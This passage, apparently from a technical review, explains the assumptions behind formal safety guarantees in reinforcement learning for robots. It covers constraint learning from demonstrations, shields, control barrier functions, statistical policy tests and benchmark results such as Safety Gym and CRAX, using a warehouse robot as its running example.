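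Lindner and colleagues also prove that the demonstrations can't guarantee the safety of any policy outside the mixtures, because some set of constraints fits all the demonstrations and forbids that policy. A robot that averages 5 seconds near people and 5 seconds above walking pace looks safer than either driver, but it isn't a mixture of them. The recordings alone can't show that less of either is always better, because they fit equally well with a rule against blocking the aisle by driving too slowly.

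Kim and colleagues object that a learner limited to replaying the experts can't generalize and may do very badly on a new task. This is true when the features record every action in every square, because any mixture of demonstrations is then a replay, but it is too strong when the features are broader. In a driving simulator, Lindner and colleagues learned constraints from cars that turned left or right at a junction, then used them to train a car that went straight on. With broad features, however, the guarantee again depends on realizability. If danger depends on being in the forklift corner and no feature records that, a robot that parks there can have the same average features as a mixture of safe demonstrations and so be classed as safe.

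The method also needs many demonstrations before it permits a policy as good as the best safe one. The number depends on how many corners the true safe set has as a geometric shape. With 4 features and 5 constraints, the set typically has 25 corners, and the theorem requires about 3,100 demonstrated policies for 95% confidence that no reward is lost. With 10 features and 20 constraints, it requires more than a billion. Safety doesn't depend on having that many, and about 200 were enough for good driving in the simulator. Sometimes, however, the program couldn't find a policy inside the permitted set, and the car stood still in front of the junction.

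The safety guarantee is exact only if the program is given each driver's true averages. Estimating them from recordings adds error. With 4 features, 5 constraints, 200 drivers and γ = 0.99, keeping the excess cost below 1 with 95% probability takes about 2,000 runs from each driver. The guarantee also requires the demonstrations to be safe. If one driver regularly cuts the forklift corner, the permitted set will include that corner.

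Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, seek a compromise that lets a robot depart from demonstrated behaviour but gives it little incentive to keep doing so. At each step, the robot receives the ordinary reward if its state appears safe and a penalty if it doesn't. They prove that, when every state is labelled either safe or unsafe, the estimated value of an unfamiliar action never exceeds that of the nearest demonstrated actions.

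In practice, the program estimates a probability *p* that a state is safe and blends the two:

> *p* × reward + (1 − *p*) × penalty

Suppose an unfamiliar step earns 100 if the state is safe and −10 if it is unsafe. A program that labels the state unsafe values the step at −10, but one that gives it a 50% chance of being safe values the step at 45, which beats a familiar step worth 10. Papadopoulos and Vouros state that their inequality may fail once the labels are probabilities, and they add a training term that encourages it to hold. The theorem therefore explains the method's design but doesn't cover the program that people would run.

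### New jobs, new doors and heavier robots

A company usually wants to reuse a learned constraint on jobs that nobody recorded. Lindner and colleagues prove that there may be no single penalty that enforces the constraint when added to every job's reward. In the earlier example, a penalty of 0.4 per forbidden second makes the shortcut and the detour equally rewarding. If the shortcut earns 60 more than the detour on another job, the same penalty subtracts only 20, so the robot always takes the shortcut. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the penalty for a violation differ between jobs while keeping the cost function the same.

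They also prove a guarantee for new jobs, provided that the recorded jobs and the future ones are random draws from the same distribution. With enough recorded jobs, the robot does about as well as the experts on average, in both reward and true cost. To estimate the average excess cost within ε for each of *M* candidate cost functions, their lemma asks for roughly

> log(*M*/δ) × (2*T*)² / ε²

jobs. With 100-step runs, a million candidates, δ = 0.05 and ε = 1, that is about 670,000 different jobs. The average also hides rare cases, as the budget does. If the job from P to Q makes up one run in a thousand, a robot that drives through Y every time on that job barely changes the average. And if the company starts selling garden furniture and the mix of jobs changes, the assumption no longer holds.

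Changes to the building cause a different problem. Suppose the only way into the forklift corner is a narrow passage where the robot can't turn round. A constraint on entering the passage is enough to explain why drivers avoid it, so the smallest explanation puts no constraint on the corner itself. If the company later opens a second door into the corner, the learned constraint won't stop the robot from using it.

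*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) proves a limit for the reverse problem, in which the constraint is known and the program learns the reward. Under some technical conditions, a learned reward must equal the true reward up to a constant to keep working after every small change in how the world responds to actions and every change of budget. Demonstrations in one environment can't identify the reward that precisely when the program may consider every possible reward function. A cost acts in training like a negative reward, so learned costs probably face a similar limit, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

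Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also give a remedy. The demonstrations determine the true reward exactly if it depends on a few known features and those features pass an algebraic test. An engineer can run the test when the robot's dynamics are known, but it doesn't establish that the features are the right ones. If the true reward can't be expressed with those features, the program still returns the reward under which the expert looks least mistaken, and the output may not show that anything is wrong.

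Qadri and colleagues studied what happens when the robot changes. A fast, heavy robot has to avoid both the forbidden patch and every combination of position and speed from which it can no longer stop in time. Together, these states are called a backward reachable tube. A safe expert never enters any of the tube, so safe demonstrations can't distinguish the patch from the states that lead inevitably into it. They prove that constraint learning recovers the whole tube, given a perfect solver and an expert who sometimes visits every state outside it.

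The tube depends on which robot the drivers used. If they drove a heavily loaded robot, a nimble one trained under the same constraint will stay further from the benches than it needs to. If they drove a nimble robot, the learned set is close to the patch itself, and a heavy robot must learn to brake early to respect it fully. In theory, then, moving a constraint between robots can reduce efficiency but not safety. This assumes a perfect solver and demonstrations that visit every safe state. Qadri and colleagues used about 200 start and goal pairs, and they attributed the errors in their learned constraints to limited coverage.

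### A specification that is itself an estimate

When a person writes a specification, as Hoare did for sorting, the theorem doesn't cover whether the specification matches what the customer wants, but a reader can at least compare the two.

When a program infers the specification, part of the gap moves into the theorem's assumptions. One assumption is that the true cost function belongs to the class, which for the warehouse means that the program can represent every danger in the building. Another is that the experts visit every safe state, which means that their forty hours of driving covered everywhere the robot could go without causing harm. If either assumption is false, the theorem is still true but gives no assurance about this robot.

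The "true cost function" in these theorems is the one that the expert obeyed. If the drivers never knew that a shelf in one aisle was about to collapse, a method that recovered their constraint perfectly would still send the robot down that aisle. Someone has to inspect the shelf to find that danger, because collecting more recordings from the same drivers or checking the proof again won't reveal it.

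## Guarantees that check or filter a trained policy

Theorems about training usually assume that the program found nearly the best policy at each stage, which nobody can confirm for a deep network. An engineer can avoid this assumption by adding a guarantee after training. A filter between the policy and the motors can replace dangerous actions with safe ones, or the engineer can test the finished policy on enough runs to put an upper bound on its failure rate. Both guarantees hold even if training went badly, but they depend on other assumptions.

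### Shields

An engineer computes a shield from a formal safety property, such as "the robot never enters a marked square", and a model of everything the environment might do in response to each action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review in Communications of the ACM, describes the basic calculation, which works backwards from the states that break the property:

1. Mark every state that breaks the property as dangerous.
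2. Find each state in which, whatever the agent does, the environment could respond by moving it to a dangerous state. Mark that state too.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

In every unmarked state, at least one action keeps the agent among the unmarked states, however the environment responds. The shield allows only such actions, so an agent that starts in an unmarked state never reaches a dangerous one. The proof doesn't depend on the policy, so it holds for any policy, even a random one, both during and after training.

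*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that learns to control the valve on a 100-litre hot-water tank. Water flows in at up to 2 litres a second while the valve is open, and out at up to 1 litre a second. The tank must not overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. If the valve opens at 93 litres and nobody draws any water, the tank holds 99 litres three seconds later. From 94 litres it would reach 100 and break the limit. The shield therefore blocks the valve from opening above 93 litres, several seconds before the tank could overflow.

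Now suppose the mains pressure rises and water flows in at 3 litres a second. Opening the valve at 93 litres adds 9 litres, and the tank overflows even though the shield worked as designed. The theorem is still true, because Alshiekh and colleagues count any behaviour that the model rules out as a win for the shield. The model has to rule some behaviour out, because no shield could work in every possible world. This also helps in practice, because a gain of 3 litres in one second shows that the model is wrong, and the controller can raise an alarm.

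Other errors are harder to notice. According to the review, a shield can keep a robot out of any state marked "collision" but can't ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. If the camera mistakes a crouching packer for a tote, the shield will calculate correctly from a false description of the aisle.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that generates the model from a simulator with a single command, so the user doesn't have to write it or even look at it. This avoids copying errors, but a user who never reads the model is less likely to notice that the simulator leaves something out, such as forklifts.

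### Shields that allow some risk

If people can step into an aisle at any moment, a shield that forbids all risk may have to keep the robot parked. In such cases, engineers give each outcome in the model a probability, and the shield blocks only actions that make an accident too likely. Small errors in these probabilities can matter a lot because the risk builds up over many steps. With a modelled risk of 1 in 100,000 per step, the chance of an accident in 10,000 steps, which take less than three hours at one step per second, is 1 − 0.99999^10,000, or about 10%. If the true risk per step is three times as high, the chance is about 26%.

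A probabilistic shield can also exceed its limit when the model is perfect. Suppose the limit is a 10% chance of an accident over four steps, and a certain shortcut carries a 10% risk each time. Taking it once is acceptable. But the common design described in the review checks at each step only whether the agent could still meet the limit from its current state, ignoring the risk it has already taken. An agent that survives the shortcut may therefore take it again, and if it does so four times, its total risk is 34%.

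*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, June 2026) addresses both problems. Its shield tracks how much of the risk budget is left and replaces each estimated probability with a range that very probably contains the true value. To calculate these ranges, the program tries each action in each state many times and counts the outcomes. The shield then assumes the worst combination of probabilities within the ranges. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if the ranges contain all the true values, every policy the shield permits stays within the risk limit.

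The assumption about the ranges holds only with a stated confidence, and that confidence must cover every transition at once. A model with 1,000 states and 10 actions has up to 10 million transitions. For 95% confidence in all of them together, each range can have only a 5 in a billion chance of being wrong. The range for an outcome that never occurred in *N* trials runs from 0 to about 20/*N*. After 20,000 trials per action, the largest number in Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' experiments, an unseen accident could still have a probability of 1 in 1,000. Lowering that limit to 1 in 100,000 would take 2 million trials of each action in each state, or 20 billion in total.

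No number of trials can prove that an unseen outcome is impossible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that an engineer knows which transitions can occur or that every possible transition has at least a known minimum probability. If that minimum is 1 in 1,000, enough trials will very probably reveal every transition. But a wheel that locks once in 50,000 steps violates this second assumption, and an engineer relying on the first is most likely to overlook rare faults like that.

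In tests, shields built by treating estimated probabilities as exact often missed the required safety level when data were limited, while the robust shields met it. The robust shields also lowered reward, and with too few samples the program couldn't build one at all.

A company that can't experiment freely can use recordings instead, as in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Forty hours of driving at one step per second gives 144,000 steps, an average of about 14 for each of the 10,000 combinations of state and action. With the ranges described above, an outcome that never appeared in 14 trials could still have a probability of about 75%, so a shield that has to assume the worst would block almost every action.

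### Falling back on a cautious policy

Goodall and Belardinelli's recovery-based shielding trains a second policy only to avoid accidents. Before each step, the shield estimates the risk of taking the main policy's proposed action and then handing control to this backup. If the risk is below a threshold, the shield allows the action. Otherwise the backup acts. The per-step thresholds must add up to no more than the total risk limit, so a 1% limit over 1,000 steps allows an average of 1 in 100,000 per step.

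The theorem requires the backup's risk to be below the total limit from every starting state. As printed, it doesn't seem to account for this initial risk being added to the thresholds. Suppose the limit is 1% over two steps, with a threshold of 0.5% for each. In the first step, every action carries a 0.9% risk, so the backup takes over. In the second, the main policy proposes an action with a 0.4% risk, which the shield allows. The total risk is about 1.3%. A simple repair is to require that the backup's initial risk and all the thresholds add up to no more than the limit.

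How the shield estimates the risk depends on what the engineer knows. If the engineer knows the transition probabilities, the shield can calculate the risk exactly, and the guarantee applies from the first step of training. If the program has to estimate them, the guarantee requires many visits to every combination of state and action. With 1,000 states, a 1% threshold and dangers that appear within ten steps, each combination needs more than a billion visits, ignoring constants and logarithms. The third version learns the risk directly, without a model, and its guarantee applies only once learning has converged.

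Goodall and Belardinelli also built a version for deep networks that uses a learned model of the environment to predict the results of an action. Their guarantee extends to this version if the model is accurate enough. For a robot that works from camera images, nobody has a way to prove that it is.

### Barrier functions and reachability

Shields work most naturally with a finite list of states. For continuous quantities such as position and speed, engineers often use a control barrier function *h*, which assigns a number to each state and is never negative in a safe one. *Safe Control Design through Risk-Tunable Control Barrier Functions* (2023) gives a step-by-step version of the defining condition. In every state where *h* is at least zero, some available action must ensure that

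> *h*(next state) ≥ (1 − η) × *h*(current state)

Here η is a constant between 0 and 1. If *h* is not negative now, the right-hand side isn't negative, so *h* can't be negative at the next step or any later step. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) explains that if such a function exists, a controller can keep the system inside the safe set. From the actions that satisfy the condition, the filter usually picks the one closest to the policy's proposal.

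Suppose the warehouse robot drives straight towards a forbidden patch at 1.6 metres per second and can brake at 3.2 metres per second squared. The distance to the patch is not a valid barrier function. At 10 centimetres the distance is still positive, but even with full braking the robot covers 14 centimetres in the next tenth of a second. The engineer has to subtract the stopping distance:

> *h* = distance − speed² / 6.4

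At 1.6 metres per second the stopping distance is 0.4 metres, so *h* reaches zero when the robot has just enough room left to stop. Full braking keeps *h* constant, which always satisfies the condition.

The calculation depends on the assumed deceleration. If a heavy load halves it, the robot needs 0.8 metres to stop. A filter that acts only when *h* reaches zero will then let the robot roll 40 centimetres into the patch, even though the proof about *h* is correct.

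Reachability analysis finds the largest possible safe set, rather than one limited to what a convenient formula can describe. It works backwards from the unsafe states, as the shield calculation does, but for continuous motion. The amount of computation grows very quickly with the number of variables. A grid with 100 values per variable needs 10,000 points for two variables and a trillion for six. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) explains that this is why researchers train neural networks to act as barrier functions, even though the networks are not guaranteed to be correct.

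Training only encourages a network to satisfy the condition at the states in its data. The guarantee also requires verifying the condition everywhere else. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) adapts the usual region-splitting method for verifying neural networks so that it bounds the network's slope as well as its value. The resulting program verified six networks in times ranging from under two seconds to 36 minutes. An older kind of solver took more than ten minutes on the easiest network and ran out of time on two others.

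These are useful advances, but most of the networks had only two layers of 64 neurons, and their inputs were a few numbers describing the state rather than camera images. The verifier also assumes that the equations of motion are correct, and it is vulnerable to the same rounding errors as other neural-network verifiers.

In *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025), Li, Hu and colleagues likewise train a filter, then verify it and use any counterexamples to improve it. They obtained verified filters for four standard control problems. Their filter is "model-free", but the guarantee for such a filter can still depend on assumptions about how the robot moves, which a buyer could easily miss. In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, training needs no model, but the safety certificate applies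 only if the system's motion is linear.

An engineer who has no equations can check a barrier function at sampled states, but must assume a limit on how fast the functions involved change to draw conclusions about the states in between. If the barrier function *h* can change by at most 2 per metre, a value of 0.1 at one point guarantees that *h* isn't negative anywhere within 5 centimetres. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses limits like this for both the barrier function and the robot's motion. But its method has to estimate these limits, and if an estimate is too low, it could certify a region that contains a violation. The number of samples it needs also grows exponentially with the number of variables.

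### Testing the finished policy

A statistical test needs no model and no special function. It treats the policy as a sealed box and counts what happens.

In a 2019 paper in Science, Philip Thomas and colleagues built such a test into the learning program, using methods they called Seldonian. The program uses one part of its data to choose a candidate policy and the rest to calculate an upper limit, at the required confidence, on that policy's expected cost. If the limit is within budget, the program releases the policy. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", which most learning programs never do.

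A standard formula gives the upper limit for a cost between 0 and 1, measured on *n* independent runs:

> average cost + √( ln(1/δ) / (2*n*) )

Suppose the budget is 25 seconds in forbidden patches per 1,000-second run (0.025 of the run), and the candidate averages 0.01. For 95% confidence, the second term must be no more than 0.015, which takes about 6,700 runs, or 77 days of driving for one robot. A program can sometimes reuse recordings of an older policy by giving more weight to the actions the new policy would take more often. This works only if the old policy sometimes took those actions.

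The test data must also stay separate from the choice of policy. If an unsafe policy has a 5% chance of passing and a company tests twenty such policies, each on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A company that keeps adjusting its robot until it passes therefore has much less than 95% confidence in the result.

When the tests produce no failures at all, the calculation is simpler, and is the same as for CompCert's million clean tests. The highest failure rate *p* that would still give *N* independent episodes a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

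> (1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *N* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.00, and for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. So

> *p* ≈ 3/*N*

A company needs about 30,000 episodes without a failure to support a claim that a policy's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. If each episode lasts 1,000 seconds, one robot would take nearly a year to run them. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 episodes. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used 15 episodes for each measurement of their shields' safety. By the same rule, even 15 episodes without a failure support only a claim that the failure rate is below roughly 20%. Their theorem gives much better assurance than their tests, as long as its assumptions hold.

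PAC and scenario bounds extend this reasoning to cases where the program uses the sampled runs to fit something, such as the boundary of a safe region. Fitting makes the result look safer on those runs than it is, so the bound has to account for the number of adjustable quantities. For one well-behaved class of problems, fitting ten numbers raises the limit from 3/*N* to about 16/*N*, so a limit of 1 in 10,000 would require about 157,000 runs.

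Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, fit two such boundaries to sampled runs, one stricter than the other. Safety is uncertain in the states between the two, so Prashant and Easwaran generate new training situations there to improve the policy. This is a sensible way to use limited training. But the guarantee applies only to the policy that produced the runs, so each round of improvement requires new samples.

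### When deployment differs from the tests

All these statistical bounds assume that the test runs are independent and come from the same distribution as the runs in deployment. Prashant and Easwaran list differences between training and deployment among the obstacles to safety, yet call the assumption that sampled runs represent deployment "trivial". In a warehouse, that assumption is probably the hardest one to satisfy.

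Suppose a robot passes 30,000 runs on a dry floor, and in deployment the floor is wet on 1% of runs. If the robot fails on one wet run in ten, its overall failure rate could be about 1 in 900, rather than 1 in 10,000. More testing on a dry floor would not reveal this. If the new conditions only change how often familiar situations occur, the failure rate can rise only so much. If no situation becomes more than twice as common, the rate can at most double. There is no such limit when a situation is new, and an attacker who chooses the conditions can make the test results irrelevant.

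Test runs may not be independent even when nothing changes. If the company makes its 30,000 runs in thirty days, and the main danger is something that lasts all day, such as a badly parked pallet, it has tested only about thirty separate situations. By the 3/*N* rule, that supports the claim that failures occur on fewer than one day in ten.

### Which assumption carries the weight

Each kind of guarantee depends mainly on a different assumption, and a company can check some of these assumptions more easily than others while the robot is running.

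| Guarantee | Main assumption | What can expose an error in operation | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | The model includes everything the environment can do, with probabilities that are right or cautious | A single event that the model rules out | A rare event that is more likely than the model allows |
| Barrier function | The equations of motion are right, or the functions belong to a class that changes slowly enough between samples | A step on which *h* falls faster than the condition allows | A sudden change in a place the robot seldom visits |
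| Statistical test | The test runs are a random sample of the runs in deployment | A change in how often common situations occur | A rare situation that the tests never included |

The barrier function has an advantage here because the robot can compare the predicted and actual values of *h* at every step. The overloaded robot's weak brakes would show up the first time it slowed down hard, quite possibly in an empty aisle. A statistical test gives no such early warning of rare failures, since the clearest sign that the failure rate is too high is an accident. Steier recommends measuring how well the data cover the situations a policy will meet, and holding the policy back if coverage is poor. That can catch a gap that somebody knows how to measure, but it would miss wet floors if nobody recorded whether the floor was wet.

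None of these checks tests whether the constraint itself is right. Yang and Sibai's method infers from expert demonstrations which states are unsafe, then trains a barrier function on those labels. In four simulated tasks, the result performed about as well as a barrier function trained on the true labels. But the demonstrations have to cover the safe states well, and the filter enforces whatever the labels contain, so if the learned function marks the forklift corner as safe, the filter will let the robot drive in.

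A shield built from the same labels would also let the robot into the corner, and a statistical test that used them would count 30,000 trips through the corner as successes. A filter adds more protection if the company bases it on a different source. If an engineer walks the floor and lists the shield's forbidden squares without looking at the learned constraint, the robot will enter the corner only if both the constraint and the engineer's list omit it.

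## Experiments on whether guaranteed methods keep their constraints

A simulator can report the true constraint cost of every step, so researchers can train a policy with a method that has a formal guarantee, run it and count its violations. If the policy exceeds its limit, either an assumption failed, the program differed from the algorithm, or the bound was too loose to rule the result out. The theorem remains valid in each case, but a buyer could not have used it to predict what the robot would do.

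### Safety Gym and its successors

In 2019, OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots drive to a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding dangerous patches of floor, fragile vases, pillars and moving objects. Each run lasts 1,000 steps. In its own tests, OpenAI set a limit of 25 unsafe steps per run.

The developers tested CPO, whose bound can be vacuous, against two Lagrangian methods, which adjust a penalty on unsafe steps as the primal–dual method does. They trained each method three times on each of 18 tasks. For comparison, they trained PPO, a standard algorithm that ignored the safety constraint. The table gives each method's results as a percentage of PPO's.

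| Method | Reward | Cost above the budget |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 100% | 100% |
| CPO | 78% | 59% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24% | 2.6% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33% | 1.8% |

On a task where PPO had an average cost of 125, 100 over budget, these percentages would put CPO's average cost at 84 and PPO-Lagrangian's at about 28.

This result contradicted the tests by Achiam and colleagues, in which CPO kept costs close to the limit. One of CPO's inventors helped to build Safety Gym, so it's hard to dismiss the result as a rival's. Safety Gym's developers blamed approximation errors in CPO and thought their tasks were harder than the earlier ones. They left out a part of the original program that predicted failures and chose the training settings by hand, so the comparison may be a little unfair to CPO.

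The Lagrangian methods came much closer to the budget, even though their theory assumes a nearly perfect solver at each value of the Lagrange multiplier. But some of that safety came from inactivity. On the tasks with a four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian barely exceeded the budget but earned practically no reward. CPO went further over budget on those tasks than PPO did.

A much larger comparison had similar results. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained seven safe methods and plain PPO on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten runs of 500 million steps for each combination. The budget was again 25.

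| Method | Tasks within budget, out of 24 | Tasks with the highest reward among safe methods |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 3 | 2 |
| PPO with costs subtracted from the reward | 12 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23 | 2 |
| PID Lagrangian (a smoother price adjustment) | 19 | 1 |
| FOCOPS (small updates, like CPO) | 20 | 6 |
| P3O (a penalty that grows after violations) | 17 | 8 |
| CRPO (alternates between raising reward and cutting cost) | 14 | 3 |
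| Sauté (shows the agent its remaining budget) | 6 | 1 |

The title of the paper that introduced Sauté includes "almost surely safe", and the CRPO paper's title includes "convergence guarantee". But Sauté did worse than subtracting costs from the reward, and CRPO did only slightly better. How strong the guarantees sounded was therefore a poor basis for choosing between these methods.

Tomilin and colleagues rewrote all the methods for their own simulator, so a low score may reflect their version or its settings. PPO-Lagrangian, PID Lagrangian and FOCOPS stayed close to the budget under most of the many settings they tried. Reward depended more on the settings. On a block-pushing task, changing one setting unrelated to safety raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward from no more than 34 to about 81, which put it ahead of FOCOPS.

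Two of the eight easiest tasks didn't test safety, because PPO stayed within budget on them even though it ignores the safety constraint. On another, in which a humanoid robot has to keep below a speed limit, PPO-Lagrangian, PID Lagrangian and P3O all finished within budget but had exceeded it during training. P3O's average excess over all of training was larger than the budget. If a robot learned in a working warehouse, its result at the end of training would not reflect most of the danger it had posed while learning.

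The tests above gave the robots convenient measurements, such as the distance to each hazard. When Tomilin and colleagues used camera images instead, no method, not even plain PPO, learned anything useful on five of the eight tasks. On the other three, the constrained methods got less reward and didn't reliably stay within budget.

### Seeds and averages

A number called the seed determines the random numbers that training starts from, and two seeds can produce very different policies. To measure this, Tomilin and colleagues trained every method with 20 seeds on the easiest level. With two seeds, the 95% confidence interval for a final score typically extended about 90% either side of the average. With three seeds it extended 40% either side, and with five, 22%.

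Suppose a method has an average cost of 20 over three seeds. With a margin of 40%, its true average could be from 12 to 28, so the test can't show whether it meets a budget of 25. The interval can also be misleadingly narrow. On two tasks it was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three happened to give similar results. Experiments in this field commonly use three seeds, as the 2019 Safety Gym results did.

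An average cost also doesn't show how often, or by how much, individual runs exceed the budget. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports an average cost of 36.1 over 1,200 test runs of PPO-Lagrangian on a task with a simulated car. About 21% of the runs went over budget, and nearly two-thirds of those (13% of all runs) cost more than four times the budget.

That experiment tested whether warnings from an AI model that interprets images would make the car safer. The average cost fell slightly, to 34.7. But when the researchers compared policies with the same seed and amount of training, the warnings helped in four pairs and hurt in two. They concluded that the warnings made no detectable improvement, although reporting only the averages could have suggested one.

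*SB-TRPO* (2025) reports each method's reward and its safety probability, which is more informative than an average cost. It marks a method's reward as the best only if the method's safety probability is at least 50%. That threshold is reasonable for comparing research methods on hard tasks, but very low for a machine that works near people.

None of these tests can establish that accidents are rare. Tomilin and colleagues evaluated each finished policy on 128 runs. By the 3/*N* rule, even 128 runs without a violation would support only the claim that fewer than about 1 run in 43 goes wrong. A benchmark with a few dozen runs can expose a policy that often breaks its constraint, but a company that needs fewer than one failure in 10,000 runs has to do its own, much longer tests.

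### Violations under learned constraints

In the experiments so far, the training program received the true cost. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tests programs that have to infer it from demonstrations. The demonstrations came from other programs trained under the true constraint, which was always a simple limit, such as "don't go further back than −3" or "stay at least 20 metres from other cars". The table gives the percentage of 100 test runs in which the resulting policy broke the true constraint at least once.

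| Task | GACL | BC2L | MECL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner (Half-Cheetah) | 0% | 47% | 40% | 0% |
| Four-legged robot (Ant) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 58% | 73% | 39% |
| Walking robot | 0% | 0% | 19% | 7% |
| Swimming robot | 42% | 84% | 88% | 59% |
| Motorway, speed limit | 14% | 33% | 31% | 24% |
| Motorway, distance limit | 19% | 33% | 41% | 31% |

VICRL, which estimates a range of possible constraints instead of a single one, had the lowest average violation rate, about 23%. GACL's rate was 25%, but partly because it drove badly, earning a reward of −19.3 on the motorway with a speed limit, compared with −0.9 for VICRL. In the pendulum task, the larger rewards lie on the side where the limit is, and every method broke the limit in at least 39% of runs.

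These rates don't contradict a safety theorem. MECL and VICRL build on a statistical approach called maximum entropy, and Kim and colleagues point out that earlier work of this kind didn't guarantee that the learned policy would satisfy the constraint. But the results do show that constraints are hard to infer, since the programs often failed even when the constraint was a limit on a single number. A warehouse has many dangerous patches of different shapes, so its constraints would probably be harder to infer.

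In a more recent test, Papadopoulos and Vouros used people as the experts. They recorded 40 demonstrations for each of four tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. The people controlled the robots by keyboard and never incurred any cost. The table compares SafeQIL, the method Papadopoulos and Vouros proposed, with VICRL. It lists each method beside the ordinary training program it is built on, which ignored safety. The figures are average costs per run over three seeds.

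| Task | SAC, no constraint | SafeQIL, built on SAC | PPO, no constraint | VICRL, built on PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to goals | 49 | 34 | 57 | 63 |
| Drive in a circle | 392 | 29 | 409 | 5 |
| Press buttons | 299 | 70 | 432 | 35 |
| Push a box | 245 | 57 | 239 | 56 |

Both methods removed most of the cost on three of the tasks, so they did learn something from the demonstrations. But neither came close to the experts' cost of zero, except perhaps VICRL on the circle task. On the first task, VICRL was no safer than the program that ignored safety. Both methods also performed the button and box tasks badly, with negative average rewards, while the people had earned 14.1 and 7.5.

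Results also varied widely between seeds. SafeQIL's average cost of 70 on the button task had a standard deviation of 73, so at least one of the three robots must have been far more dangerous than the average.

Papadopoulos and Vouros also tuned the methods to improve the balance between reward and true cost. This is a fair way to compare methods in a simulator, but the warehouse company couldn't do it. Nobody could measure the true cost there, which is why the company turned to a learned constraint. Its results would probably be worse.

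Kim and colleagues proved a theorem about their method and also tested it. They gave their program demonstrations from a simulated four-legged robot that obeyed a speed limit. After ten rounds of the game between the policy player and the constraint player, the learned limit was within 0.006 of the true one. The learned policy's true cost over a run was still 21.6 higher than the expert's, because learning the limit accurately doesn't ensure that the policy obeys it.

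This result is consistent with the theorem. If the constraint player's average regret shrinks as 1/√*N*, then after ten rounds of 1,000-step runs the theorem permits an excess of about 1,000/√10, or 316, ignoring constants. The robot did far better than the guarantee required. In a second task, with a limit on position, its cost was 134 lower than the expert's.

The same experiments support the theorem's claim that the expert needn't be optimal. When Kim and colleagues added random errors to the expert's actions, the program no longer recovered the exact constraint, but the robot still got more reward than the expert and was just as safe.

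### Programs that depart from their algorithms

A theorem about an algorithm covers a program only if the program carries out that algorithm. Appendices often reveal that it doesn't. Kim and colleagues are unusually open about their changes, which include these:

- In the theorem, the constraint player uses a method whose average regret provably shrinks. In the program, it trains a neural network to output 1 for the robot's behaviour and −1 for the expert's.
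- The theorem never lets the robot's learned cost exceed the expert's. The program starts with a looser limit, by 20 on the speed task and 100 on the position task, and tightens it gradually, because training can otherwise fail to start.
- The program tells the policy the current value of the constraint, which Kim and colleagues found crucial for successful training. The published algorithm doesn't mention this.
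- The policy begins each round by copying the demonstrations, which saves time.

Each change is sensible, and some may not invalidate the proof. For instance, copying the demonstrations doesn't matter if the solver still finds the best permitted policy. The neural network is a more serious change because the safety half of the theorem depends on its regret shrinking, which nobody has shown.

When the robot enters an unfamiliar state, SafeQIL is meant to find the closest demonstrated state and use it to limit how highly it rates the unfamiliar one. But the printed formula picks the demonstrated state with the lowest cosine similarity, which is the least similar one. This is probably a notation error, with "similarity" written for "distance". Readers can't tell from the paper whether the program has the same error, and the proof would look the same either way.

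Papadopoulos and Vouros also removed parts of SafeQIL to see what each contributed. When they removed the training term that encourages the inequality in their theorem to hold, the average cost on the first task fell from 34 to 29, but the standard deviation across seeds rose from 2.7 to 14. They conclude that the term makes safety more consistent. That may be right, but three seeds are weak evidence, and the results don't suggest that this term, the part of the method closest to the theorem, lowers the average cost.

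### Breaking one assumption at a time

An experimenter can also break a single assumption on purpose and see how quickly safety deteriorates. The constraint-inference benchmark tested the assumption that experts behave safely by mixing random actions into the demonstrations until 20%, 50% or 80% of them broke the true constraint. Violations by the learned policies rose significantly, especially for GACL and BC2L. MECL was the most robust, but its performance also fell sharply at 80%. A company whose drivers cut the forklift corner on one trip in five therefore has reason to check the recordings before it trains anything.

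The benchmark also added random noise to the robots' movements. The methods mostly handled it until the noise became fairly large. For two of them, moderate noise reduced violations because it led the program to infer a stricter constraint. So a broken assumption doesn't always make a robot less safe, and experiments can show which assumptions matter most.

A broken assumption can also be hard to notice. When Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested shields that treated estimated probabilities as exact, the ones that fell short on safety often earned high rewards, so someone who monitored only reward would often have preferred them.

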